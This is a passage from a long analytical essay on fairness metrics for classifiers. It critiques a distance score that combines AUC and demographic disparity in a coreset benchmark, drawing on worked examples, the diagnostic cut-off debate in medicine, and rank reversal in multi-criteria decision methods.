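This argument is strong when an organisation has a fixed threshold, but weaker for a benchmark such as the coreset experiment. No organisation has chosen the experiment's threshold of 0.5 for a practical reason, and future users of the data may choose a different one.

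If only the decisions at one threshold matter, the measure of performance should also describe those decisions, and AUC does not. With accuracy in place of AUC, the distance scores in the ten-person example are 0.632 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.283 at 0.65 and 0.5 at 0.95, so selecting nobody is no longer the best option.

But accuracy is a poor safeguard when one outcome is rare. On KDD Census, a classifier that gives everyone the more common label has an accuracy of about 93.7% and a distance of 0.063. Han, Chi and colleagues' uncorrected network has an accuracy of 94.9% and a DD of 0.036, so its distance is also 0.063. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a classifier labels correctly. It avoids this problem because it is always 0.5 for a classifier that gives everyone the same label.

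Another option is to restrict the share of people the classifier may select. *Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making* (2025) combines a maximum DD with a minimum and maximum acceptance rate. If the ten-person example required a DD of at most 0.2 and an acceptance rate between 20% and 50%, only thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7 would qualify.

De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, take a position between one threshold and all of them. They agree that thresholds vary, since marketing budgets, lending capacity and the number of fraud investigators can change after training. But they consider ABPC and ABCC too strict, because both count disparities at thresholds that no organisation would use. Equalising the scores of people who would never be selected can make predictions worse without changing any decision. They therefore measure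 the area only above the lowest plausible threshold, τ:

ABCC_τ = ∫_τ¹ |F₀(x) − F₁(x)| dx

With τ = 0.6, the ten-person example has an ABCC_τ of 0.08. Dividing by the length of the range, 0.4, gives an average DD of 0.20. Without this division, narrowing the range would by itself tend to make the classifier look fairer.

*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) requires parity only at a chosen list of thresholds. This would suit, for example, a lender with one cut-off for automatic approval and another for manual review. If the list contains every value the model can predict, the condition becomes parity at all thresholds.

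Both approaches still depend on the scale of the scores. Halving the ten people's scores would reduce ABCC_τ to 0, because nobody would score above 0.6. Defining the range by the number of people selected solves this problem. If a lender expects to approve between one and four of the ten people, the possible values of DD are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, with an average of 0.3. Rescaling the scores doesn't change these values, and they exclude the case where the lender approves nobody.

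## The case against equal selection rates as the goal

The distance score, the trade-off curves and the measures that average over thresholds all treat a gap between two groups' selection rates as a fault. Some critics disagree. If the groups differ in ways that matter to the decision, equal rates can be the wrong goal, and a score based on DD may favour the wrong model no matter how it weighs DD against AUC.

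### The same standard, different rates

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) use diabetes screening as an example in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They estimated people's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race, using survey data on about 15,000 US adults. The disease is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among White Americans (9%). A blood test is inconvenient, so it is worthwhile only above a certain risk, which they set at 1.5%, following earlier medical research.

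| Policy | Threshold, Asian Americans | Screened | Threshold, White Americans | Screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 1.5% | 81% | 1.5% | 69% |
| Same selection rate | 2.2% | 75% | 1.0% | 75% |

The first policy has a DD of 0.12. The second removes the gap by denying the test to the 6% of Asian Americans whose risk is between 1.5% and 2.2%, and giving it to the 6% of White Americans whose risk is between 1% and 1.5%. Both sets of people are worse off, and nobody else gains, because there are enough tests for everyone. Yet the distance score would improve, because DD falls to 0 and AUC stays the same.

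Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Whether a policy holds both groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, here those with a risk close to 1.5%. A selection rate also counts everyone far above the margin, so it depends on how risk is distributed within each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every pair of risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person has equal selection rates. In the exceptions, a tiny change in either distribution could make the rates unequal.

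Leaving race out of the risk model doesn't help. Asian Americans have a higher risk than White Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a race-blind model underestimates their risk. A nominal threshold of 1.5% then works like a threshold of 3% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. The gap in selection rates would reverse, and a smaller share of Asian Americans than White Americans would get the test despite their higher risk.

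The argument is weaker when places are limited or when selecting one person affects others. A college, for example, may value both a diverse class and academic preparation. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that several other fairness definitions almost always lead to admissions policies that are worse for both diversity and preparation than some alternative. They note that this result does not extend to demographic parity, so equal admission rates can be a reasonable compromise. In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) also accept that lenders might have good reason to set different standards for different groups, since this could improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

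### Levelling down

DD can also fall because one group loses and nobody gains, which philosophers call levelling down. The ten-person example has already provided a case of this. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 was a Pareto improvement in DD and AUC, but it wasn't one for the people concerned:

| Decision rule | Selected, group 1 | Selected, group 0 | DD | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.605 |
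| Threshold 0.65 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.215 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 for group 1, 0.15 for group 0 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.080 |

If selection means a job interview, two people in group 1 lose their interviews under the higher threshold, and group 0 gains nothing. The last two rules have the same distance score, even though nobody gets an interview under one and eight people do under the other.

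Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this problem is common. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer but misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can flag more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, the designers can still close the remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients, but this misses more cancers and helps no one.

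Fairness methods that equalize selection rates tend to lower the higher rate as well as raise the lower one. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, this happens because any common rate from 0% to 100% satisfies parity, so the methods usually equalize rates in whatever way reduces accuracy least. The decisions that can be changed with the least loss of accuracy are the uncertain ones near the threshold, and these exist in both groups.

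Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Women's selection rates rose and men's fell. This is weaker evidence than the cancer example, because women gained, and the researchers acknowledge that the men's loss might have been necessary. They also cite a clearer case, a study by Zietlow and colleagues of fairness methods for computer vision. Most of these methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates while lowering the average rate for every group.

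On Adult, the FWC constraint raises the share of high earners among women in the coreset, but it also lowers the share among men, from about 31% to at most 26.3%. Without the classifier's selection rates for each group, readers cannot tell how much of the fall in DD came from selecting fewer men.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with a minimum selection rate for every group. Lowering the men's rate would then achieve nothing by itself, and they would accept a loss for one group only if another group's gain required it, as it can when the number of jobs is fixed. The choice of a minimum also depends on what the label means. In Communities and Crime, where a positive label is harmful, a maximum rate would make more sense.

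Critics object to using demographic disparity to decide which model to deploy, not to using it as a warning sign. A distance score used for model selection is open to this objection.

### Equalized odds

A common alternative to demographic parity is equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

P(h = 1 | D = 1, Y = y) = P(h = 1 | D = 0, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

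Here h is the classifier's decision, D is the group and Y is the true label. In hiring, qualified men and women would have the same chance of an interview, and so would unqualified men and women. A classifier that makes no mistakes meets this condition, but its DD equals the difference between the groups' base rates.

In the ten-person example at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier selects all three positive people in group 1 but only one of the two in group 0. It also selects one of the two negative people in group 1 and none of the three in group 0. The true positive rate and the false positive rate are therefore each 0.5 higher in group 1 than in group 0.

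Equalized odds usually conflicts with demographic parity. If b is a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates, its selection rate is b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR. When both groups have the same TPR and FPR,

DD = |b₁ − b₀| × |TPR − FPR|

If the base rates differ, DD can be 0 only when TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier selects people with positive labels and people with negative labels at the same rate.

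Xiong and colleagues checked whether FWC was on the Pareto frontier for fairness and performance under each definition. These are the versions that were:

| Dataset | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | ε = 0.01, 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
| German Credit | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.01, 0.1 |
| Crime | all three | ε = 0.1 |
| Drug | all three | none |

FWC reaches the frontier for demographic parity in nine of twelve cases, including at least one on each of the four datasets, but it does so for equalized odds in only four cases. No version reaches the equalized odds frontier on Drug, where FWC's advantage in DD and AUC was clearest. Xiong and colleagues explain that their constraint targets demographic parity and can't guarantee that other measures will improve. They don't report the equalized odds values, so where FWC misses the frontier, it could be just short of it or far from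 it.

The results for demographic parity also depend on leaving the rivals uncorrected, since corrected k-medoids matches or beats every version of FWC on Crime.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues' objection also applies to equalized odds. With the same 1.5% threshold for everyone, 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes would get the test, compared with 67% of White Americans without it. Equalising these rates would again require different thresholds.

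### A flawed index of disagreement

In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure how much fairness metrics conflict. The experiment used face recognition models, which predict whether two photographs show the same person. Alsayed split people into four groups by the first letter of their names and compared accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates, but did not include demographic parity or equalized odds.

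The proposed index averages two kinds of disagreement between each pair of measures, one in their rescaled values and one in how they rank the groups. An index of 0 means perfect agreement. Alsayed reports values from 1.10 to 1.14 for one model and from 0.99 to 1.05 for another, and interprets these as substantial disagreement.

But in Alsayed's own table of results, the groups rank in the same order on all three measures, from the first group, with the highest accuracy and lowest error rates, to the last, with the lowest accuracy and highest error rates. The formula seems to count this as disagreement because a high value is good for accuracy but bad for error rates. It gives about 0.91 for the table as written, and about 0.02 if accuracy is first converted into an error rate.

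The high index is therefore poor evidence that fairness measures conflict. The gap in false positive rates shrank as the threshold rose, while the gap in false negative rates grew, which is better evidence of a conflict. The FWC results are more relevant here because they compare demographic parity with equalized odds directly.

### When accuracy and fairness improve together

Another objection is to the word "tradeoff", which suggests that fairness must reduce accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with US property tax assessments, using 26 million home sales in 2,844 counties. Local officials estimate what each home is worth and tax it accordingly. Their estimates tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax.

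The study measures fairness by this regressivity, not by selection rates. One of its three measures divides the average ratio of assessed value to sale price by the ratio of total assessed value to total sale price. Suppose a $100,000 home is assessed at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. Their ratios, 1.2 and 0.9, average 1.05, and the ratio of the totals is 0.95. Dividing 1.05 by 0.95 gives about 1.11, which counts as regressive because it is above 1.03.

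Smith and colleagues first compared models that used three property features with models that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of these. They then added census data about neighbourhoods to models based on existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of these.

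A model with little information makes estimates that are too close to the average, so it overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones. Better information corrects both errors. But accuracy can also improve while fairness gets worse. For example, owners of expensive homes appeal more often, so appeals can correct their assessments but leave the errors for cheaper homes.

These results don't show that DD and AUC can always improve together. A perfectly accurate property assessment is perfectly fair by the study's measure, but a perfectly accurate classifier can have a large DD. Smith and colleagues also warn that tradeoffs may be more common where assessments are already close to the best achievable.

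Similarly, in the coreset experiment on Adult, one version of FWC gave both a higher AUC and a lower DD than the full training data, probably because the full-data network was far from the best achievable result.

### The case for parity when labels are biased

The best reason to keep DD is that, unlike AUC and equalized odds, it does not rely on recorded outcomes, which may reflect past discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of arrest records. Police often arrest Black people at different rates from white people who commit the same offence, especially for minor drug offences. A model that predicts arrests can therefore overstate the risk that Black people will offend.

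Consider two groups of 100 loan applicants, with 50 qualified people in each. Past loan officers approved all 50 in group 1 but only 25 in group 0, and their decisions became the recorded labels. One classifier reproduces the records perfectly, while another selects exactly the qualified people:

| Classifier | DD | AUC against the records | t | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
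| Reproduces the records | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Selects the qualified people | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Both classifiers have equal true positive rates, so the first satisfies equalized odds and the second does not. The first also has the better AUC. Only DD counts against the biased classifier, but its effect is large enough to give the right classifier the better distance score.

However, all these numbers would be the same if the records were correct and the other 25 people in group 0 were unqualified. The distance score would then favour a classifier that approves 25 people who should not get loans. Choosing between the two classifiers therefore requires evidence from outside the dataset about whether the records are correct.

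In the coreset experiment, the label in the German Credit dataset is a past credit decision, which could itself have been discriminatory. The incomes in the Adult dataset may be accurate, but unequal pay or promotion could have contributed to the gap between men and women.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather use a less biased label than require equal selection rates. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less prone to bias than arrests for minor offences, but Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that there is no easy solution. Requiring equal selection rates corrects accurately for biased labels only if the groups' true outcome rates are equal or nearly equal.

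US law on disparate impact has treated unequal selection rates as a reason to investigate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. The requirement had little to do with job performance. If it had been necessary for the job, the unequal promotion rates would have been legal.

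## How much disparity a point of AUC offsets

People who accept equal selection rates as a goal still have to decide how much that goal matters compared with AUC. The distance score treats its two terms alike, but this still determines how much disparity a point of AUC offsets, and that amount varies widely. In the coreset experiment, t measures almost only AUC on German Credit and mostly disparity on Crime.

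### The implied price

The exchange rate is the rise in DD that would cancel a small gain in AUC and leave t unchanged. Since t² = (1 − AUC)² + DD², t stays the same when

(1 − AUC) × ΔAUC = DD × ΔDD

so one point of AUC (0.01) offsets (1 − AUC)/DD points of DD. This is the price that the score puts on AUC, measured in disparity. The averages that Xiong and colleagues report imply very different prices:

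| Dataset and method | AUC | DD | Points of DD per point of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, FWC (ε = 0.01) | 0.67 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Adult, FWC (ε = 0.05) | 0.75 | 0.07 | 3.6 |
| Crime, FWC (ε = 0.01) | 0.83 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Drug, individually fair coresets | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.9 |
| Crime, K-Median coresets | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

The two measures trade one for one only when DD equals 1 − AUC. The rate of 11 points of DD per point of AUC holds only for tiny changes, because it falls quickly as DD rises. Raising that classifier's AUC by one point, from 0.67 to 0.68, would offset a 5.6-point rise in DD, from 0.03 to 0.086.

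On German Credit, t is within 0.01 of 1 − AUC for all three versions of FWC and all seven competing methods. Ranking the ten by t gives the same order as ranking them by AUC, with DD only breaking ties. If the strictest version of FWC removed its remaining disparity, its t would fall from 0.331 to 0.330. On Crime, t is within 0.04 of DD for every competing method, and an AUC of 1 would lower t for K-Median coresets by only about 0.01.

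The amount of AUC needed to offset a point of disparity can reasonably vary with the size of the gap. Someone might think a gap of 45 points between two groups is a serious problem and a gap of 3 points hardly matters. Squaring DD expresses that view, because each extra point of disparity then counts in proportion to the disparity already there. Someone who thinks every point of disparity is equally bad needs a different formula.

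### Different formulas, different winners

On German Credit, a random sample has the best distance score. It has 2 points more AUC than the strictest version of FWC but also 4 points more DD, so neither is better on both measures. Which one comes out ahead depends on the formula:

| Formula | FWC (ε = 0.01) | Random sample | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from AUC = 1, DD = 0 (lower is better) | 0.331 | 0.318 | Random sample |
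| Sum, (1 − AUC) + DD (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.38 | FWC |
| Product, AUC × (1 − DD) (higher is better) | 0.650 | 0.642 | FWC |
| Distance from AUC = 0.69, DD = 0 (lower is better) | 0.036 | 0.070 | FWC |

The standard deviations here are about 0.1, so the table shows how the formulas behave rather than which method is better. But rounding in the published averages can't explain the disagreement between the distance and the sum.

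A little algebra shows where that disagreement comes from. If S is the sum of the two shortfalls, 1 − AUC and DD, and G is the gap between them, then

t² = (S² + G²)/2

The distance therefore penalises imbalance between the two shortfalls as well as their total. The random sample has a larger total than FWC, 0.38 against 0.36, but it ranks ahead because its shortfalls differ by 0.24 and FWC's by 0.30.

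Ranking models by the sum or the distance is equivalent to ranking them by a generalised mean, which raises each value to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. The sum corresponds to a power of 1 and the distance to a power of 2, and higher powers give more influence to the larger value. *Fair Enough* (Han et al.) uses the generalised mean to combine fairness results from several groups or classes. When it is used to combine the two shortfalls on German Credit, FWC is ahead for powers from 1 to about 1.37, and the random sample is ahead for higher powers. Choosing 2 over 1.3 would be hard to justify from any principle of fairness.

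### Rescaling AUC

The amount of disparity a point of AUC offsets also depends on how AUC is scaled. DD runs from 0 to 1, but the useful range of AUC is only 0.5 to 1. Replacing AUC with 2 × AUC − 1 stretches this range, so that chance scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. This doubles the shortfall from 1 and quadruples its square, so a point of the original AUC offsets four times as much disparity.

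This changes the order on the Drug dataset:

| Method | AUC | DD | t | t with rescaled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWC (ε = 0.05) | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.209 | 0.404 |
| FWC (ε = 0.01) | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.216 | 0.423 |
| K-medoids | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.233 | 0.418 |
| K-means | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.242 | 0.409 |

K-medoids and k-means both overtake the strictest version of FWC, even though they have two and three times its disparity, respectively. Rounding in the published averages could account for the new gaps, but not for the strictest version's original lead over k-medoids. The middle version of FWC stays in first place.

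One clear advantage of rescaling AUC is that it raises the distance of a trivial classifier that scores everyone the same from 0.5 to 1. On Crime, K-Median coresets barely beat that classifier on the original scale, but with rescaled AUC they would beat it by a wide margin, with a distance of 0.485.

However, the argument about useful ranges also applies to DD, which reaches at most 0.45 in the coreset experiment. If a DD of about 0.5 is the worst that anyone expects in practice, one should double DD too. Doubling both shortfalls doubles every distance and restores the original order.

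### Where to put the ideal point

The distance also depends on which AUC counts as ideal. In an appendix to *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues compare two options for the ideal performance, a perfect score of 1 and the performance of the uncorrected model, which is an accuracy of about 0.82 on their biography dataset. They consider the second option sensible because most fairness methods reproduce the uncorrected model when their strength is zero.

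They prove that moving the ideal from the lower value to 1 favours models with better performance. Suppose a model's performance is below the old ideal by a, and the new ideal is higher by b. Then

new distance² = old distance² + 2ab + b²

The b² term is the same for every model, but 2ab is larger for models with worse performance. If two models were equally far from the old ideal, the one with better performance is therefore closer to the new ideal.

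The amount of disparity that one point of AUC offsets depends heavily on the ideal AUC, A*. It equals (A* − AUC)/DD points. For the strictest version of FWC on German Credit, one point of AUC offsets 11 points of disparity if the ideal is 1, but only 0.67 if the ideal is 0.69, the best AUC among the methods that shrank the data. This is why FWC leads by a wide margin in the last row of the German Credit table.

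FWC beats the random sample if the ideal AUC is below 0.78, ties with it at 0.78, and loses to it above that. The uncorrected network that Han, Chi and colleagues trained on German Credit had an AUC of 0.786, so the two methods would almost tie if the ideal were based on what a well-trained network can achieve.

There is a good case for setting the ideal AUC at an achievable level. The features in this dataset can't perfectly predict who will get credit, so every method has some unavoidable shortfall. Measuring from an AUC of 1 counts that shortfall against every method and increases the disparity that a point of AUC offsets. But with a lower ideal, a Pareto improvement is no longer guaranteed to lower the score.

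Using the area under the performance-fairness curve avoids this choice. Han and colleagues note that moving the ideal point adds the same region to every method's area, so the methods' ranking doesn't change.

### When a new rival changes the order

The original DTO normalises by the best observed results, so adding a method can reverse the ranking of two others. On German Credit, with AUC as performance and 1 − DD as fairness, this DTO is 0.042 for the strictest version of FWC and 0.070 for the random sample.

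Adding Han, Chi and colleagues' network to the comparison would raise the best AUC from 0.69 to 0.786 and leave the best DD at 0, from the trivial k-means classifier. The random sample would then score 0.141 and FWC 0.151, reversing their order even though neither method has changed.

Decision theorists call this rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), a paper on a common method for choosing between options with several criteria, explains that some critics see such reversals as violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this principle, a preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Dividing by the best option's value, rather than by a total over all the options, partly remedies the problem because a new option then affects the other options' scores only if it sets a new best value.

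Even a new best value doesn't always change the order. *PEJWAK* (2026), which proposes another method for decisions with several criteria, removed options from a dataset one at a time. Every removal changed at least one normalisation limit, but five caused no reversal. The paper also proves that fixed limits prevent this kind of reversal, because each option's normalised values then depend only on its own results.

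According to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), some type of rank reversal occurs in almost every method of this kind, and its implications are still in dispute. In a benchmark, though, rank reversal is a serious drawback, because readers want to know whether one coreset method beats another, and the answer should not depend on whether the researchers also tested a third.

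Like Xiong and colleagues, *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) measures distance from fixed ideals, such as 100 for accuracy and 0 for a gap in error rates, but it averages over more measures. Its performance measures are accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which overlap considerably. The choice of measures also implicitly sets how much disparity a gain in performance offsets, because adding another performance measure gives performance more weight.

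### The same dispute in medicine

Medical researchers have argued for years about a very similar rule. A diagnostic test often produces a number, and doctors need a cut-off above which they treat the result as positive. Raising the cut-off usually lowers the test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) and raises its specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears). One popular rule chooses the cut-off whose point on the ROC curve is closest to the corner where both are perfect. It minimises

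(1 − sensitivity)² + (1 − specificity)²

The main alternative, Youden's index, maximises sensitivity plus specificity, which is the same as minimising the sum of the two unsquared shortfalls.

In *The Inconsistency of "Optimal" Cutpoints*, Perkins and Schisterman (2006) criticised the intuitively appealing closest-to-corner rule. They showed that it can choose a different cut-off from Youden's index and that, for any given weighting of the two kinds of error, only Youden's index guarantees the lowest overall rate of misclassification.

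Froud and Abel (2014), in *Using ROC Curves to Choose Minimally Important Change Thresholds*, take the opposite side. They wanted to find the smallest improvement on a back pain questionnaire that patients consider important. The data came from a trial with 1,334 participants, who also rated their own recovery. For patients who received only the standard care, the results after a year were as follows, with the sums of squares from the paper's *Correction* (2015):

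| Cut-off on the 24-point scale | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum of shortfalls | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 87.5% | 59.0% | 0.535 | 0.184 |
| 4 points | 76.6% | 66.3% | 0.572 | 0.169 |
| 5 points | 65.6% | 78.1% | 0.563 | 0.166 |

The sum is lowest at 3 points and the sum of squares at 5. Another rule, which makes sensitivity and specificity as close as possible, gives 4 points. The choice of rule can therefore change how many patients a trial reports as improved.

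Froud and Abel prefer the sum of squares when sensitivity and specificity are equally valuable. They argue that the simple sum can select a cut-off that is very good on one measure and poor on the other. They also consider the simple sum more affected by noise, because many points on the curve near the best cut-off have almost the same sum.

The squares do not weight sensitivity and specificity equally in the usual sense. Moving the cut-off from 3 to 5 points loses 21.9 points of sensitivity and gains 19.1 points of specificity, which is a net loss if a point of each is worth the same. The move still scores better on the squares because they also give credit for balance between the two measures, as t does on German Credit.

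Despite the dispute, *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* and *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* both still present the rule alongside Youden's index as a standard option.

Perkins and Schisterman's argument applies only partly to the distance score. Missed cases and false alarms are both mistakes about individual patients, so one can count them, weigh them by their consequences and choose the cut-off with the lowest total. AUC and DD have no such common unit, so the argument doesn't prove that adding 1 − AUC to DD is better than calculating a distance. But it shows that closeness to an ideal point doesn't justify a choice by itself, and that anyone who rewards balance should have a reason to value it.

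### Making the price explicit

Defenders of the distance score can reply that when one method has the better AUC and another the better DD, any ranking of the two requires deciding how much disparity a point of AUC offsets. Refusing to combine the measures leaves that decision to readers, who may be less consistent than a formula.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a ranking without a value judgment, but it doesn't justify the weights in t. Researchers who use such a score should state the weights and check whether reasonable changes to them alter the ranking.

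A simple check is to calculate the price at which two methods tie. On German Credit, the random sample has 2 points more AUC and 4 points more DD than the strictest version of FWC, so they tie if one point of AUC is worth 2 points of DD. Below that price, FWC is better. The same calculation for the uncorrected results on all four datasets gives:

| Dataset | Best version of FWC near the tie | Closest rival | Price at which they tie |
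|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ε = 0.05 | none | FWC is ahead at any price |
| German Credit | ε = 0.01 | random sample | 2 |
| Crime | ε = 0.1 | k-means and k-medoids | 4 |
| Drug | ε = 0.05 | k-means | 9 |

On Adult, the middle version of FWC has a higher average AUC and a lower average DD than every rival, so no choice of weights can put a rival ahead. On Crime and Drug, a user would have to value AUC much more highly than DD to prefer a rival. The order is in doubt only on German Credit. The published averages have just two decimal places, so FWC and its rival could tie there when a point of AUC offsets anywhere between 1 and 5 points of DD.

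These figures also explain the original rankings. On German Credit, a point of AUC under t offsets 11 points of disparity at FWC's result and 4.4 at the random sample's. Both are above the 2 that the random sample needs to win. On Crime, a point of AUC offsets less than 1 point of disparity for k-means, k-medoids and the loosest version of FWC, far below the 4 that k-means or k-medoids would need to beat FWC.

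The check is just as useful after the rivals are corrected for fairness. On Drug, corrected k-means has an AUC of 0.82 and a DD of 0.09, compared with 0.80 and 0.06 for the middle version of FWC. Xiong and colleagues report a distance of 0.21 for both. The two methods tie if a point of AUC offsets 1.5 points of DD. The simple sum lets it offset only 1 point, so FWC has the lower, better score, 0.26 compared with 0.27. On the distance with rescaled AUC, k-means has the lower score, 0.37 compared with 0.40.

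## Comparing scores between datasets

The strictest version of FWC has a distance score of 0.22 on Crime and 0.33 on German Credit. Crime has the better score because its labels are easier to predict, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.67. Its outcome is less fair, with a DD of 0.13 compared with 0.03. Neither distance score shows how close the classifier is to the best result its dataset allows.

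### Base rates and the cost of parity

A classifier that labels everyone correctly has a DD equal to the base-rate gap, so even perfect predictions can have a distance score above 0. That score would be 0.2 in the ten-person example, about 0.20 on Adult and 0.07 on KDD Census.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that unequal base rates limit the accuracy of any classifier with equal selection rates. If DD is 0, then

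Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |b₁ − b₀|

where Err₀ and Err₁ are the shares of each group that the classifier labels wrongly, and b₀ and b₁ are the base rates. If parity is only approximate, the limit is lower:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |b₁ − b₀| − DD

A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only if the classifier mislabels some of its members, so the difference is at most the group's error rate. Group 0's selection rate is therefore within Err₀ of b₀, and group 1's is within Err₁ of b₁. The two selection rates differ by exactly DD, so the gap between b₀ and b₁ is at most Err₀ + DD + Err₁.

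Selecting the two highest scorers in each group of the ten-person example gives a DD of 0. The only mistake is rejecting the positive person in group 1 who scored 0.55. The error rates are 0.2 and 0, so their sum equals the limit.

On Adult, where Zhao and Gordon find a base-rate gap of 0.197, equal selection rates mean that at least one sex must have an error rate of about 10% or more. Xiong and colleagues don't give the groups' base rates for German Credit, Crime or Drug. The three steps still provide a rough guide, because they imply that DD and the base-rate gap differ by at most the sum of the groups' error rates. On Crime, the network trained on all the original records had a DD of 0.45 and an AUC of 0.92, so the base-rate gap is probably large. On German Credit, its DD was 0.06, but its AUC of 0.66 is too low to infer much about the base rates from this.

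Actual errors can be far above the limit. At one setting, Zhao and Gordon's adversarial training on Adult lowered DD from 0.189 to 0.032. The sum of the two error rates was already 0.275 before the correction and rose only to 0.295, compared with a limit of 0.165 at the lower DD.

The limit also doesn't apply to AUC. Suppose a classifier ranked everyone in Adult perfectly but selected only the top 11.3% of each sex, which is the women's base rate. It would wrongly reject 19.7% of all men, yet its AUC would be 1 and its DD and distance score would both be 0. A classifier that labeled everyone correctly would have a worse distance score, 0.197.

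With accuracy in place of AUC, the gap between the groups' base rates would set a minimum distance. If the two groups are the same size, the overall error rate is at least (gap − DD)/2, so the smallest possible distance is gap/√5, reached when DD is a fifth of the gap. This minimum is 0.09 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.22 for a gap of 0.5. A distance of 0.22 could therefore be the best possible result on a dataset with the larger gap but a mediocre one on a dataset with the smaller gap.

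### Splitting AUC by group

AUC depends on the groups too. The 25 pairs in the ten-person example fall into four kinds:

| Positive person | Negative person | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Group 0 | Group 0 | 6 of 6 |
| Group 1 | Group 0 | 9 of 9 |
| Group 0 | Group 1 | 3 of 4 |

These add up to 23 correct pairs out of 25, which gives the AUC of 0.92. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) call the share of correct pairs in each of the last two rows an xAUC (cross-group AUC). The two values are 1 and 0.75, so positive people in group 0 are more likely to rank below a negative person from the other group.

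Within-group AUCs can hide such a difference. On COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, Kallus and Zhou's model had an AUC of 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants. But it correctly ordered only 60% of the pairs made up of a Black defendant who had not reoffended and a white defendant who had reoffended violently. With the races reversed, it correctly ordered 81%.

The overall AUC is an average of the four values, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, which depends on the dataset. Suppose that group 1 contained 80% of the positive people and group 0 contained 80% of the negative ones. The easy pairs in the third row would then make up 64% of the total instead of 36%. If the classifier ordered the same share of pairs correctly in each row as before, AUC would still rise from 0.92 to 0.96.

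A classifier can reach an AUC well above 0.5 using group membership alone. Based on Zhao and Gordon's figures for Adult, a classifier that gave every man the same score and every woman a lower one would have an AUC of about 0.62. In the coreset experiment, the network trained on all the Adult records reached only 0.66.

Removing differences between the groups' scores can therefore lower AUC without worsening the ranking inside either group. In an earlier example, replacing ten people's scores with their ranks within their own groups lowered AUC from 0.92 to 0.90. Positive people in group 0 now outrank negative people in group 1 in all four pairs, up from three. But positive people in group 1 now get only 7.5 of their 9 pairs against negative people in group 0, down from all 9, counting a tie as half.

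Whenever group 1 has the higher base rate, the third kind of pair is more common than the fourth, so the loss tends to outweigh the gain. The third kind is 2.25 times as common as the fourth in the ten-person example and about 3.5 times as common in Adult if group 1 is men.

Kallus and Zhou tested a similar adjustment on real data. They transformed one group's scores without changing the order of people within that group, and chose the transformation that made the two cross-group values nearly equal.

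| Dataset | Groups | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | under 25, 25 and over | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| COMPAS | Black, white | 0.743 | 0.730 |
| Adult | Black, white | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | women, men | 0.771 | 0.772 |

The adjustment lowers AUC by two points on German Credit and leaves it unchanged on Framingham. It was meant to equalize ranking across groups rather than bring DD to 0, and Kallus and Zhou use it to illustrate how much distortion equality would require, not to recommend it. Still, it shows that the same kind of correction can lower AUC by different amounts on different datasets while preserving the ranking within each group.

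This could explain some of FWC's loss of AUC on Crime. Reporting the four kinds of pairs separately would show how much of the loss came from worse ranking within the groups.

### What each dataset allows
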